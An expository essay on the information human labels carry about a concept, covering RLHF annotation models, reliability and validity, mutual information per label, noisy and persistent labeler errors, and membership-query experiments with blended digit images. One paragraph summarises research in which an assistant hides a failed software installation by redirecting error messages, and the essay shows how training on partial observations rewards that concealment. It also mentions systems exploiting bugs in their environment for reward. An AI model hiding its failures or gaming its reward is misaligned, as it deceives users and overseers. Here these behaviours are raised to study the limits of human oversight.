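# Are human labels meaningful on inputs that people cannot interpret?

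## What does a human label measure?

Many AI systems learn from human answers. People name what a photograph shows, mark an email as spam, or pick the better of two chatbot replies, and a program adjusts a model until its outputs match their answers. Suppose one of these people has to name the digit in an image that is a grey blur about halfway between a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 7. After looking at it for a while, she clicks "7". *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes such a blur among the questions that a learning program put to people, who answered very inconsistently. In the stored data, her label is identical to the one somebody else gave to a clear 7, and training uses both in the same way, but it is much harder to say what hers is evidence of.

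Her recorded answer is a *label*, and she is the *labeler*. A label can be a category, a rating or a choice between two items, and a labeler can be a paid annotator, a participant in an experiment or an expert. In learning theory, Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) considers a learner that has to identify an unknown set within a larger universe of items. This set is the *target concept*, the distinction that the questioner wants to learn. An *oracle* answers the learner's questions about the set. In a *membership query*, the learner submits one item, and the oracle answers yes if the item belongs to the set and no if it doesn't. In Angluin's poker example, the universe contains all ordered pairs of hands, and the target concept is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner submits a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no.

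Poker suits the theory well because the rules settle every case and anyone who knows them can read the answer off the cards. The blur may have no correct label, or may have one that people cannot see. The formal definitions allow for some of these problems. Angluin and colleagues define a concept as a domain and a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each item in it, so anything outside the domain is neither a positive nor a negative example. They also allow an oracle to give an omission ("I don't know") or an error (a 0 or 1 that differs from the function's value). A human labeler can do either. But many labeling tasks are *forced choices* with no option to decline, so an "I don't know" is recorded as a digit, such as a 5 or a 7.

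*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on labels, into four steps. First, labelers rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developers then combine the rankings, perhaps by majority. Next, they use the resulting *preference feedback* to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a score that predicts how people would rate it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. (Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.) Labelers see only a small sample of outputs and the reward model scores the rest, so a defect in the labels can affect text that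 no labeler has read.

### What a label can be about

The click on "7" might be informative about the target concept, which here is whether the image is a 7. Most people who collect labels use labelers to learn about the target concept, such as whether a digit is a 7 or whether a proof is correct.

The label might instead be informative about the labeler. A vision scientist could show her the same blur to learn how an ambiguous shape strikes people, and then "7" is a good answer. If the labeler is sincere and paying attention, nothing about the image could make it wrong. The same is true of questions of taste, when the developers only want to record which of two poems she likes better. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a statistical model of labeling. In one version each item has a single true label that all labelers are trying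 to report, while in the other the true label may differ from person to person. The paper also offers a way to assess which version fits a given task better.

A label might instead provide information about some other system. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people strange computer-generated pictures, told them that a machine had classified each one as a familiar object, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. The machine had classified one picture, a round golden blob, as a bagel, so "bagel" was the correct label in this task even though the picture did not show a bagel.

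These are easy to distinguish in theory, but in practice the wording of the question does not reliably separate them. Zhou and Firestone asked a new group "What is this?", leaving out the story about the machine but offering the same 48 labels. About as many participants as before matched the machine more often than guessing would. Zhou and Firestone interpret this as a sign that human and machine classification generally agree. But it may also mean that people given a nonsense picture and a fixed list do much the same thing whatever the question is. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes what agreement there is to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. A forced choice also cannot record whether a picture looks *like* a thing or looks *to be* that thing, a distinction that Zhou and Firestone themselves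 note people make. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one.

The "other system" can also be a group of people. In what Coyne calls the extension model of annotation, labelers try to answer as the system's designers would, and the designers may overrule wrong answers. This is like the bagel task, but with a company in place of the classifier. Coyne also describes an evidence model, in which labels are evidence about facts or about what a community believes, and an authority model, in which a representative group of labelers has some standing to decide how the system should behave. Under the authority model, a label is closer to a vote than to a measurement, so asking whether it is accurate makes little sense.

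Much of the disagreement in this subject comes from confusing these targets. A researcher who finds that people can decipher nonsense images and another who objects that labels on such images are worthless may both be right, because the finding is about predicting a classifier and the objection is about whether the images show bagels. The same confusion affects how developers check their data. Agreement between labelers is a sensible check when they are all trying to meet one standard, but Coyne notes that it is out of place when the purpose is to record the spread of opinion in a population. If two labelers disagree about the blur, that is a problem for someone who wants to know which digit a person wrote, but an ordinary result for someone studying how blurs look.

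### How a label can fail

When the questioner does want the target concept, the simplest failure is that the labeler finds nothing relevant in the input. Someone who reads no Finnish can see every character in two Finnish condolence letters, but nothing she sees helps her judge which is more tactful. This can also happen when the input is easy to read. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a labeler who had scored the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange was only a "Hello" and the chatbot's stock greeting in return, which contains almost nothing by which to judge a reply good or bad.

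A labeler can also find evidence in the input that misleads her. Leike (2023) gives the example of computer code with subtle bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on training AI systems whose work people struggle to check. A reviewer reads a program with tidy layout and sensible names, follows the logic, and approves it, but misses a bug in a case that did not occur to her. Unlike the person with the Finnish letters, who knows that she is guessing, the reviewer has reasons for her answer, so she would not press an "I don't know" button. Other reviewers may well approve the program for the same reasons, which would make this a *shared error*, a mistake that many labelers make on the same input.

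For other inputs, it is unsettled whether the concept applies. A labeler asked whether a stool with a four-inch backrest is a chair may know everything about the stool and still have no answer. No expert can help her the way a translator could have helped with the Finnish letters, because nobody has decided whether the word "chair" covers such a stool.

The blurred digit illustrates different failures depending on where it came from. If somebody wrote a 7 and a bad scanner smeared it, the image has a right answer that the labeler cannot recover. If the smear happened to leave a curve like the one in a 5, she may label it a 5 with some confidence. If a program made the image by mixing a 5 with a 7, nobody wrote a digit, and there is probably no right answer. The smeared 7 and the mixture could match pixel for pixel, so she cannot tell from the image which one she is labeling.

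The distinction matters because the repairs differ. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. They list five sources of trouble (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeler) and argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels often call for different changes to the labeling process. For example, more careful reviewers might catch the bug but would not settle the question about the stool.

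### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, the *reliability* of labels is how far they agree with each other, either across labelers or when the same labeler answers again. Their *validity* is how far they track the target concept. The Office of Research Integrity's *2.2 Accuracy (i.e., Validity)*, US government teaching material for researchers, gives the example of a weight-loss study whose team discovers at the end that its scale added ten pounds to every reading. The readings were reliable but not valid, and weighing people again on the same scale would not have helped. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, which pushes some readings up and others down, but it does not reduce an error that always pushes the same way.

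Chew and colleagues give the same thought a form that fits labeling. Let $Y_{ijt}$ be the score that labeler $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$. In the version of their model with one shared truth,

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true value, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item itself, $\rho_i$ is the labeler's standing tendency (from severity or lack of training, say), and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error from that day's fatigue or distraction. If the labelers' tendencies and bad days cancel out, the average over many labelers approaches $\mu_j + \beta_j$, which still includes all of the item's own error. For example, if a program deserves 20 out of 100 but its polish adds 50 undeserved points, a thousand reviewers will produce a very steady average of 70.

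The team with the scale could subtract the error because it was ten pounds for everybody. The term $\beta_j$ varies with the item $j$, like a scale that adds a different amount for each person, so no single correction removes it. The formula fits the other failures less well. If the labeler's answer does not depend on the true value $\mu_j$ at all, the equation can still hold, but only because $\beta_j$ takes whatever value cancels $\mu_j$. In the stool example, there may be no true value for $\mu_j$ to represent.

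Labelers can also consistently measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could give the same scores month after month, so all three would pass a test that only checks consistency. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity. Poor reliability does suggest poor validity when the thing being measured hasn't changed, because scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting cannot all be close to its true value.

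The Office of Research Integrity describes researchers testing a scale by putting a known 25-pound weight on it three times. Developers can test labelers in a similar way, using items whose answers they already have, often from an expert. But when the inputs to be labeled are uninterpretable, the test items are usually easier to interpret than those inputs. A labeler who names a hundred clean digits correctly may still be guessing when she labels a blurred one.

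### Where uninterpretable inputs come from

An *uninterpretable input* is one in which the labeler cannot find what she needs to apply the target concept. Ordinary datasets contain only a few, because people mostly photograph things they recognise and write sentences for others to read. Uninterpretable inputs are more common when a machine selects or generates inputs by a criterion that ignores whether a person can interpret them.

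Some inputs that people cannot interpret come from programs that compose their own questions. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes methods in which the learner invents an item and asks for its label, instead of drawing one from a natural source. With handwriting, the invented items included hybrid characters that meant nothing to the people labeling them, and Settles remarks that the equivalent in language could be gibberish. Angluin described a related difficulty in 1988. To get an expert's verdict on a tumour, a program would have to generate a convincing X-ray that showed just the features it was asking about. Invented questions can still have meaningful answers. Settles also reports on a "robot scientist" that devised its own combinations of yeast mutant and growth medium and used whether the yeast thrived as the label. That label is meaningful even for a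 mixture no biologist has ever tried, because the yeast still either grows or doesn't. But a person learns to recognise digits from the ones she has seen, and may be unable to recognise anything too different.

Other uninterpretable inputs come from searches for a classifier's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone distinguish two kinds of image that these searches produce. A *fooling image* looks meaningless to people, but a classifier assigns it to a familiar category, as when it labels a set of oriented lines a baseball or coloured static an armadillo. A *perturbed image* is an ordinary picture altered slightly so that the classifier's answer changes, such as a photograph of a daisy that it now classifies as a jaguar. People can generally say what a perturbed image shows, but a fooling image gives a labeler no basis for an answer, at least if the question is what the image shows.

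Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of surprising behaviour. One is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a match. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The other is the degenerate solution, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a bug in its simulated environment. Both are *off-distribution* for a human judge, meaning unlike the cases on which she learned to judge, and they can look equally odd when she has to label them. Leike added in a later talk that as AI improves, it can attempt harder tasks, but the tasks people can reliably evaluate don't get harder. Preference feedback can make the problem worse. If a reward model overrates some peculiar kind of output, training makes that kind more common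 in the next batch that labelers have to judge.

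## When does an answer carry no information about the concept?

Suppose half of a hundred chatbot replies are good and half are bad, and somebody labels them by tossing a coin. About fifty of the labels will be correct, but anyone who reads them will know no more about the replies than before. Claude Shannon used much the same case in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If a line is so noisy that the digits received have nothing to do with the digits sent, half of them still match by chance, and the receiver could toss a coin instead. A count of correct labels is therefore a poor measure of how much information they carry about the target concept. Shannon compared the receiver's uncertainty before and after the message.

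### Bits per label

Let $C$ be the correct answer to a yes/no question about an input, such as whether a reply is good, and let $L$ be the label. The *entropy* $H(C)$ measures uncertainty about $C$ in bits. It is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. The *mutual information* between the correct answer and the label is

$$I(C;L) = H(C) - H(C \mid L),$$

where $H(C \mid L)$ is the uncertainty about $C$ that remains, on average, once the label is in. If good and bad replies are equally common, and a label is wrong with probability $e$ in either case, this becomes

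$$I(C;L) = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The function $H(e)$ is called binary entropy. A labeler who never errs provides 1 bit per label, and the coin, with $e = 1/2$, provides 0. In between, information falls faster than accuracy. Shannon's example is a line that transmits 1,000 digits a second, one in a hundred of them incorrectly. It delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong.

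A yes/no label carries at most 1 bit, however much the labeler noticed. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training language models with written feedback, applies this limit to pass/fail rewards for reasoning. Two attempts at a problem may go wrong in different places and receive the same reward of 0.

The formula $1 - H(e)$ assumes balanced classes. If ninety of the hundred replies were good, a labeler who approved everything would be right 90% of the time, but her labels would carry no information because they would be the same whatever the replies were like.

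### Why one answer has no information content of its own

These figures are averages over a set of inputs, so they don't describe any single label, and one answer can leave people less certain than they were. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, has an example with two fair coins. Let $X$ be "at least one coin landed heads", which is true three times in four, so the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. If you learn that the first coin landed tails, $X$ depends only on the other coin, and your uncertainty rises to one bit. If you learn that the first coin landed heads, your uncertainty drops to zero. The average of the two outcomes is half a bit, which is less than 0.81. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, traces the general result to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proved in 1956 that an experiment is informative "on the average" even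 though a surprising outcome may not be.

A learning program often wants to know what it would gain by asking about one particular input $x$. Here the average runs over the program's own uncertainty. Let $\theta$ stand for what it has yet to learn, such as how far the stroke of a 7 can bend before people call it a 5, and let $Y$ be the label it would receive. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write the expected information gain as

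$$I(Y;\theta \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about what the labeler will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if $\theta$ were known. Suppose an image would be a 7 under one hypothesis about the concept and a 5 under another, both hypotheses are equally likely, and the labeler clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If people split evenly on the grey blur whichever hypothesis is true, the labeler's answer is just as uncertain, but the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. A program that chose images by the first term alone would keep requesting labels for the blur. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the formula to labels on images of galaxies, attributes a large gain to confident disagreement between possible models.

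The formula measures information about $\theta$, and $\theta$ may include facts about the labeler. Suppose a program's model correctly assumes that one labeler gives every blurred image the same answer, which is equally likely to be 5 or 7. Her first answer to a blurred image then provides one bit of information about her habits and none about digits. Houlsby and colleagues allow for this by separating the parameters of interest from "nuisance" parameters and averaging over the nuisance ones.

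A harder problem is that the program computes the gain from its own assumptions. Gureckis points out that Lindley's guarantee applies to what a learner expects, and that a learner with a bad enough prior can lose certainty on average when real data come in. With labels, the danger is more often false certainty. If a program assumes that its labeler is right 90% of the time, but she is tossing a coin, it will count each toss as 0.53 bits of information and grow more confident. The gain also depends on which hypotheses the program can represent. Sollich and Saad analyse a mathematical model of this in *Learning from queries for maximum information gain in imperfectly learnable problems*. In their model, a student simpler than its teacher did worse with the questions most informative about the teacher's rule than with random examples.

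### A label cannot carry more than the labeler perceived

Between the concept and the label there are usually two intermediate steps, the input and what the labeler perceives in it. Write $P$ for her perception, including anything else she has been told about the item. If the correct answer can affect the label only by way of the input $X$ and then of $P$, the four form a chain $C \to X \to P \to L$, and the *data-processing inequality* gives

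$$I(C;L) \le I(C;P) \le I(C;X).$$

In words, each step can lose information about the concept but none can add any. Xie's lecture slides on information theory put it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof is short. The information that $P$ and $L$ jointly provide about $C$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(C;P) + I(C;L \mid P) = I(C;L) + I(C;P \mid L).$$

Given $P$, the label is independent of $C$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(C;L)$ cannot exceed $I(C;P)$.

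The chain helps locate where information is lost. When a scanner smears a handwritten 7 beyond recovery, the loss occurs between $C$ and $X$, and a better labeler would not help. The Finnish condolence letters contain everything a Finnish reader needs, so the loss occurs between $X$ and $P$. If someone sees that a reply is bad but clicks "good" by accident, the loss occurs at the last step. For the stool with the four-inch backrest, there may be no $C$, in which case the inequality does not apply.

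Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study labelers who see only part of what an AI system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can redirect its error messages so that the user never sees them. The user sees the same log whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation, so no number of her ratings can distinguish the two. If she takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training on her ratings rewards hiding them. Skalse and colleagues had earlier proved that when evaluators see everything and their choices follow a standard model of noisy preference, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of events up to a constant. Lang and colleagues build on this proof to show that when evaluators see only part of the events, a family of value functions may fit the same comparisons. In some settings this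 ambiguity disappears, but only if the learner knows what the evaluators believe about the part they can't see.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives a minimum error rate from the inequality. If a system has to work out which of $M$ equally likely things a person wants, and $K$ bits of information about it remain after her values shape her judgment and her judgment shapes her feedback, the system will pick the wrong one with probability at least $1 - (K+1)/\log_2 M$. With 1,024 possibilities and 3 bits, that is 60%. The proof concerns a decision made from one piece of feedback about a newly drawn target, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get past the limit. However, information about the target does accumulate if the target stays the same and labels err independently.

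### A hundred outputs and five reviewers

Whether information accumulates depends on how the errors are related. Suppose five reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs, half of them good, and the developers take a majority vote on each output.

| How the labels arise | Correct labels per reviewer | Bits per label | Two reviewers agree | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
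| Independent errors, 30% | 70 | 0.12 | 58% | 16% |
| Shared errors on the same 30% | 70 | 0.12 | 100% | 30% |
| Labels wrong 90% of the time | 10 | 0.53, if the reversal is known | 82% | 99% |

When errors are independent, each reviewer misjudges about 30 outputs, but seldom the same 30 as her colleagues, so a majority vote of five removes about half of the mistakes. With twenty-five reviewers, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Voting also discards information, as the data-processing inequality allows. The five labels together provide about 0.45 bits per output, but their majority provides only 0.36, because a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote produce the same result.

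Errors would be shared if 15 of the bad outputs were computer programs with tidy layout, 15 of the good ones were messy, and the layout misled every reviewer. All the reviewers would then give the same labels, so the developers would get 0.12 bits per output however many people they paid. Agreement between reviewers is the usual check on label quality, but here it would rank the worse panel higher. The reviewers who disagree with each other 42% of the time end up with 16 errors, while those who always agree end up with 30.

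Labels that are wrong 90% of the time might come from people who thought 1 was the best score on a rating form when it was the worst. Since $H(0.9) = H(0.1)$, these labels carry as much information as labels that are right 90% of the time, and somebody who knows about the mix-up can reverse them. Angluin and Laird (1988) likewise note in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that labels with an error rate above one half are good evidence about the complement of the concept. If the developers thought error rates of 10% and 90% equally likely, however, the labels would sort the replies into two groups fairly well but wouldn't show which group was the good one. To find out, the developers would need a few replies whose quality they already knew.

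### The price of independent errors

Angluin and Laird also worked out how many extra examples it takes to overcome independent errors. They imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. She searches travellers, records a verdict on each, and looks for a rule based on things like hairstyle and nervousness. Each verdict is wrong with the same probability $e$, which is below one half. She has a finite list of candidate rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest verdicts.

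A rule that misclassifies a fraction $d$ of travellers disagrees with a verdict when the rule is wrong and the verdict right, or the reverse. The probability of this is

$$d(1-e) + (1-d)e = e + d(1-2e).$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees at the rate $e$. So a rule with an error of $\varepsilon$ gives itself away only by disagreeing $\varepsilon(1-2e)$ more often. To detect a gap between two frequencies, the official needs a number of observations that grows with the inverse square of the gap, and the number of examples therefore grows as

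$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

At $e = 0.3$ this multiplies the requirement by 6.25, and at $e = 0.45$ by 100. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right for 80% of travellers. If she has 1,000 rules to choose from, their argument guarantees this after about 580 searches with perfect verdicts, 3,600 with 30% errors and 58,000 with 45% errors. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Laird had calculated a better bound in 1987. When $e$ is near one half, the information per label, $1 - H(e)$, is close to $0.72(1-2e)^2$, so it shrinks at about the same rate as the requirement grows. At exactly one half, no number of searches is enough.

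Labels that are barely better than a coin flip still work, but the official needs many of them. The official doesn't have to know the error rate beforehand, because how often the best rule disagrees with the labels provides an estimate of it.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

All of this requires each verdict to have its own independent chance of being wrong, even when the same traveller is searched twice. Angluin and colleagues call errors *persistent* when the same question always gets the same answer. If errors are not persistent, a learner can repeat a question until the correct answer is in the majority, and a changed answer at least shows that one of the two was wrong. When an error is persistent, asking a hundred times gives no more information than asking once.

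If persistent errors fall at random across the inputs, answers to related questions may expose them. Angluin and colleagues describe work by Ron and Rubinfeld, who used this approach to learn finite automata (simple machines that accept or reject strings) despite high rates of random persistent error. A persistent error can also be limited to one person. If a reviewer always misreads a piece of notation, asking her again won't help, but asking a colleague might.

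The problem is worse when errors depend on the input. Angluin and Laird give an example with only two items, $a$ and $b$, both of which belong to the concept. Item $a$ appears 10% of the time and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. Item $b$ appears the other 90% of the time and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but the rule that excludes $a$ disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that looks for the best fit will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will only make that choice more certain. This happens even though errors are independent and fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall, because the labelers are usually wrong about one uncommon kind of input.

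The official's way of estimating the error rate also fails for the reviewers who went by layout. The rule "approve tidy programs" would fit their labels perfectly, so a learner would infer that the labels contained no errors.

### What a forced choice records

A 30% error rate can also arise in a way that the table leaves out. Suppose a reviewer can judge 40 of the 100 outputs perfectly and cannot judge the other 60 at all. If she can answer "I cannot tell", she returns 40 correct answers and 60 blanks, which carry an average of 0.40 bits per output. Under a forced choice, she guesses on the 60 and gets about 30 of them wrong. Her labels then look like those of a reviewer who has a 30% chance of error on every output, and they carry 0.12 bits each. Her perception is the same in both cases, but the forced choice loses more than two thirds of the information because nobody can tell which of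 her answers were guesses.

A panel of reviewers would not recover the lost information. If all five reviewers can only guess at random on the same 60 outputs, their majority verdict on each is as random as a single coin toss, so the vote is still wrong on about 30.

Forcing a reviewer to choose yields more information than letting her decline only if her guesses are good enough. Guesses can reflect knowledge people don't realize they have. Zhou and Firestone's participants matched the classifier more often than chance on pictures that looked like nonsense. But if the reviewer's guesses on the 60 outputs were right 60% of the time, the forced labels would carry about 0.2 bits each, half as much as when she may decline those 60. Her guesses would have to be right about 76% of the time to break even.

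Learning theory supports the same conclusion. Angluin and colleagues show that if a program can learn a class of concepts efficiently despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite "I don't know" answers, because it can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary yes or no. They left open whether the reverse holds. A labeler who must choose yes or no replaces the "I don't know" before the program sees it, and the program cannot recover it.

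A learner can sometimes detect that a choice carries no information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) considers a robot that shows a person several ways of doing a task and asks which she prefers. If all the options are identical, her answer doesn't change the robot's estimate of her preferences. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) extends the point to options that differ but are about equally good, where any set of preferences could explain the answer. The robot can detect both cases by comparing the options. But two Finnish letters do differ, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that a labeler can't read Finnish. If she clicks on the left-hand one, a reward model trained on her answer will score that letter higher.

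## What happened when learning programs asked people about invented examples?

The blur between a 5 and a 7 came from an attempt to train small threshold networks faster by letting a program compose its own questions. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. If we treat an input as a point in space, the unit's output changes at a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions and a *hyperplane* in general. A two-layer network combines several of these *hidden units* to form a more complicated boundary. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that finding weights to fit a set of examples is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so probably no efficient method always works.

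Baum then proved that membership queries remove this obstacle for networks with up to four hidden units. Baum and Lang describe the search in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The program starts with one positive and one negative example. Because the network classifies them differently, at least one hidden unit's hyperplane must cross the line between them. The program asks about the midpoint, and if the answer is "positive", a hyperplane must cross the half nearer the negative example. It then asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten answers narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the line. The program then moves this point slightly in various directions and searches for the hyperplane again each time. If the inputs have $n$ dimensions, $n$ such points are enough to solve for the unit's weights. Other pairs of examples lead to the other hidden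 units.

Asking about invented examples worked very well when a machine labeled them. On one problem with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, Baum and Lang ran backpropagation, the usual training method, for 150 hours of computing time, and their networks fitted only 90% of the training data. With queries, they reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

Baum and Lang also tried the method on parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The midpoint between two such lists usually contains halves, for which parity isn't defined. They chose a definition of parity that also covered fractions, so their oracle could always give an answer, but nobody has chosen a definition of "5" that covers everything between a 5 and a 7.

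### Lang and Baum's handwritten digits

In 1992 Lang and Baum tried the method with people labelling the examples. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. The task was to separate two digits, such as 4s and 7s, with a single hyperplane, starting from one image of each. A point on the line between the two images is a blend of their pixels. At the midpoint, the strokes of both digits appear in grey, which doesn't look like anything a person would write.

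Lang and Baum let each person scan through the blends with a mouse and click on an image that seemed to be "right at the edge of recognizability". The answers they collected were therefore judgments about where a boundary lies, which are harder to make than calling an image "4" or "7". People often retell the experiment as one in which a program showed blurred images and asked people to name them. Lang and Baum considered that design but expected it to produce too many errors.

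Lang and Baum compared the result with five alternatives. Three were standard learning methods that received more labelled digits from the dataset, and all three did better. The other two were baselines that used no human answers beyond the labels of the original two images. One was the hyperplane halfway between the two images and at right angles to the line joining them. It also did significantly better, so the program would have been more accurate without the additional human answers. The other baseline, a randomly tilted hyperplane through the midpoint, was the only alternative that did worse. Lang and Baum suggested that the question was beyond human competence.

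The geometry of Baum's original method may have made the problem worse. The method finds its extra points by making small nudges, and a hyperplane fitted to points that lie close together is sensitive to errors. In two dimensions, if two points on a line are ten units apart, an error of one unit sideways in one of them tilts the line by about 6 degrees. If they are one unit apart, the same error tilts it by 45 degrees. Unlike a machine oracle, a person can't locate each point to arbitrary precision. Angluin and colleagues add that, according to studies in cognitive psychology, people are normally inconsistent when they have to decide exactly where a concept ends.

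Many researchers concluded that membership queries are of no practical use. Bary objects that the program used no further examples from the dataset, although the theory allows a learner to use them alongside membership queries. This explains why the three standard methods did better, but not why the perpendicular hyperplane did, since it had no further examples either. She also objects that finding a boundary between digits is unintuitive and that other questions would suit people better. This seems right, since the experiment shows that people are bad at placing a boundary among blended digits, and there are many other kinds of invented example.

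We should still expect trouble with invented images in general. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) considers a program that identifies flowers in black-and-white pictures of $N \times N$ pixels. There are $2^{N \times N}$ possible pictures, or about $10^{30}$ even on a 10-by-10 grid, and the vast majority do not show a flower. A program that picks pixels without regard to whether they form a flower will mostly show people pictures that have no correct species.

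### Labelers who decline or make mistakes

Theorists responded by dropping the assumption that the oracle is always right. In a model by Angluin and Slonim (1994), the labeler either answers correctly or says "I don't know". The choice is random the first time the program asks about an item, and she repeats her answer if it asks again. The program can also make an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation or an item that the rule gets wrong. Angluin and Slonim showed that a program that can ask both kinds of question can, with high probability, learn monotone DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions without negations, such as "fever and rash, or cough and chills".

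Coin tosses don't describe what happened with the digits well, because the difficult items were exactly the ones the program asked about. Angluin and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose which items receive an "I don't know". They limit how many items the adversary can choose, and allow the program more time when the limit is larger. In one version of the model, the final rule may classify these items in any way. They reason that if a person can't tell what a blur is, it doesn't matter how the rule classifies it. Monotone DNF formulas remain learnable if the program can also make equivalence queries. If the number of alternatives in the formula is fixed, membership queries alone are enough.

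In the next model, the adversary can replace correct answers with wrong ones. Programs can still learn monotone DNF formulas, decision trees and finite automata efficiently, but only if the answers to equivalence queries are correct. This is a big assumption, because somebody has to be able to find any mistake left in the proposed rule, even on items the labeler got wrong.

The limit on the number of bad answers is reasonable for a competent labeler with a few blind spots. But in the flower example, the adversary's set would contain almost every possible picture, so a guarantee that lets the learner take time in proportion to the size of that set is useless.

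Frazier and colleagues (1994) found a way to describe much larger areas of ignorance. Their "consistently ignorant teacher" may say "I don't know" only if her other answers don't already settle the question. Suppose the concept is known to be monotone and she has said yes to a patient with fever and rash. She then has to say yes to a patient with fever, rash and a cough. Her ignorance can be represented by a few rules she hasn't decided between. She answers yes or no where all the rules give that answer, and "I don't know" where they differ. Frazier and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for several cases, including a fixed number of decision trees. The learner has to reproduce the "I don't know" answers as well, so what it learns is partly a description of the labeler.

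*Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1998) assumes that the labeler is reliable except near the boundary of the concept, where natural examples are rare. This assumption fits handwriting better, because people seldom write a character midway between a 5 and a 7. Any boundary in the gap between the clear 5s and the clear 7s therefore works equally well for classifying what people actually write. However, the learner can no longer find a boundary by closing in on it, because the labeler answers the last and most precise questions least reliably. Blum and colleagues' algorithms also learn much less than is possible with a perfect oracle. According to Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, the algorithms cover regions bounded by two hyperplanes and a very special subclass of monotone DNF formulas.

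### Questions close to real examples

Awasthi and colleagues go back to assuming correct answers, but restrict the questions. A query is *$r$-local* if it differs from some real training example in at most $r$ features. With $r = 0$ the program can only learn from the examples it is given, and with $r$ equal to the number of features it can query any input. Their example is a program learning to diagnose patients. A patient record it invents from scratch may make no sense to any doctor, but a doctor can probably interpret a real record with a few entries changed, and her answer may show which entries matter.

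A small change can still produce a record that makes no sense. For example, if the program changes only the patient's sex on a maternity record, the result describes an impossible patient. Awasthi and colleagues exclude such cases in their main result by assuming that the data are *locally smooth*, which means that changing one feature never changes how common an example is by more than a fixed factor. This assumption would fail in many places in real medical records.

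Under this assumption, a program can efficiently learn any function that is a sum of a modest number of products of features, such as a shallow decision tree. The number of changes it needs grows only with the logarithms of the number of features and the number of products. Awasthi and colleagues also obtain results for larger decision trees and DNF formulas, but under stronger assumptions about the data.

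*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) shows that queries can help even when they change only one entry of a real example. Suppose the unknown rule is "fever and rash, or cough and chills", and the program has the record of a patient who has only fever and rash. It changes each entry in turn and asks whether the diagnosis still applies. The answer becomes no only when it removes the fever or the rash, so the program has found one of the rule's two conditions. This wouldn't work with a patient who had all four symptoms, because the diagnosis would still apply after removing any one of them. The algorithm therefore needs a reasonable share of the positive examples to clearly satisfy just one condition. Without queries, this learning problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers believe to be intractable.

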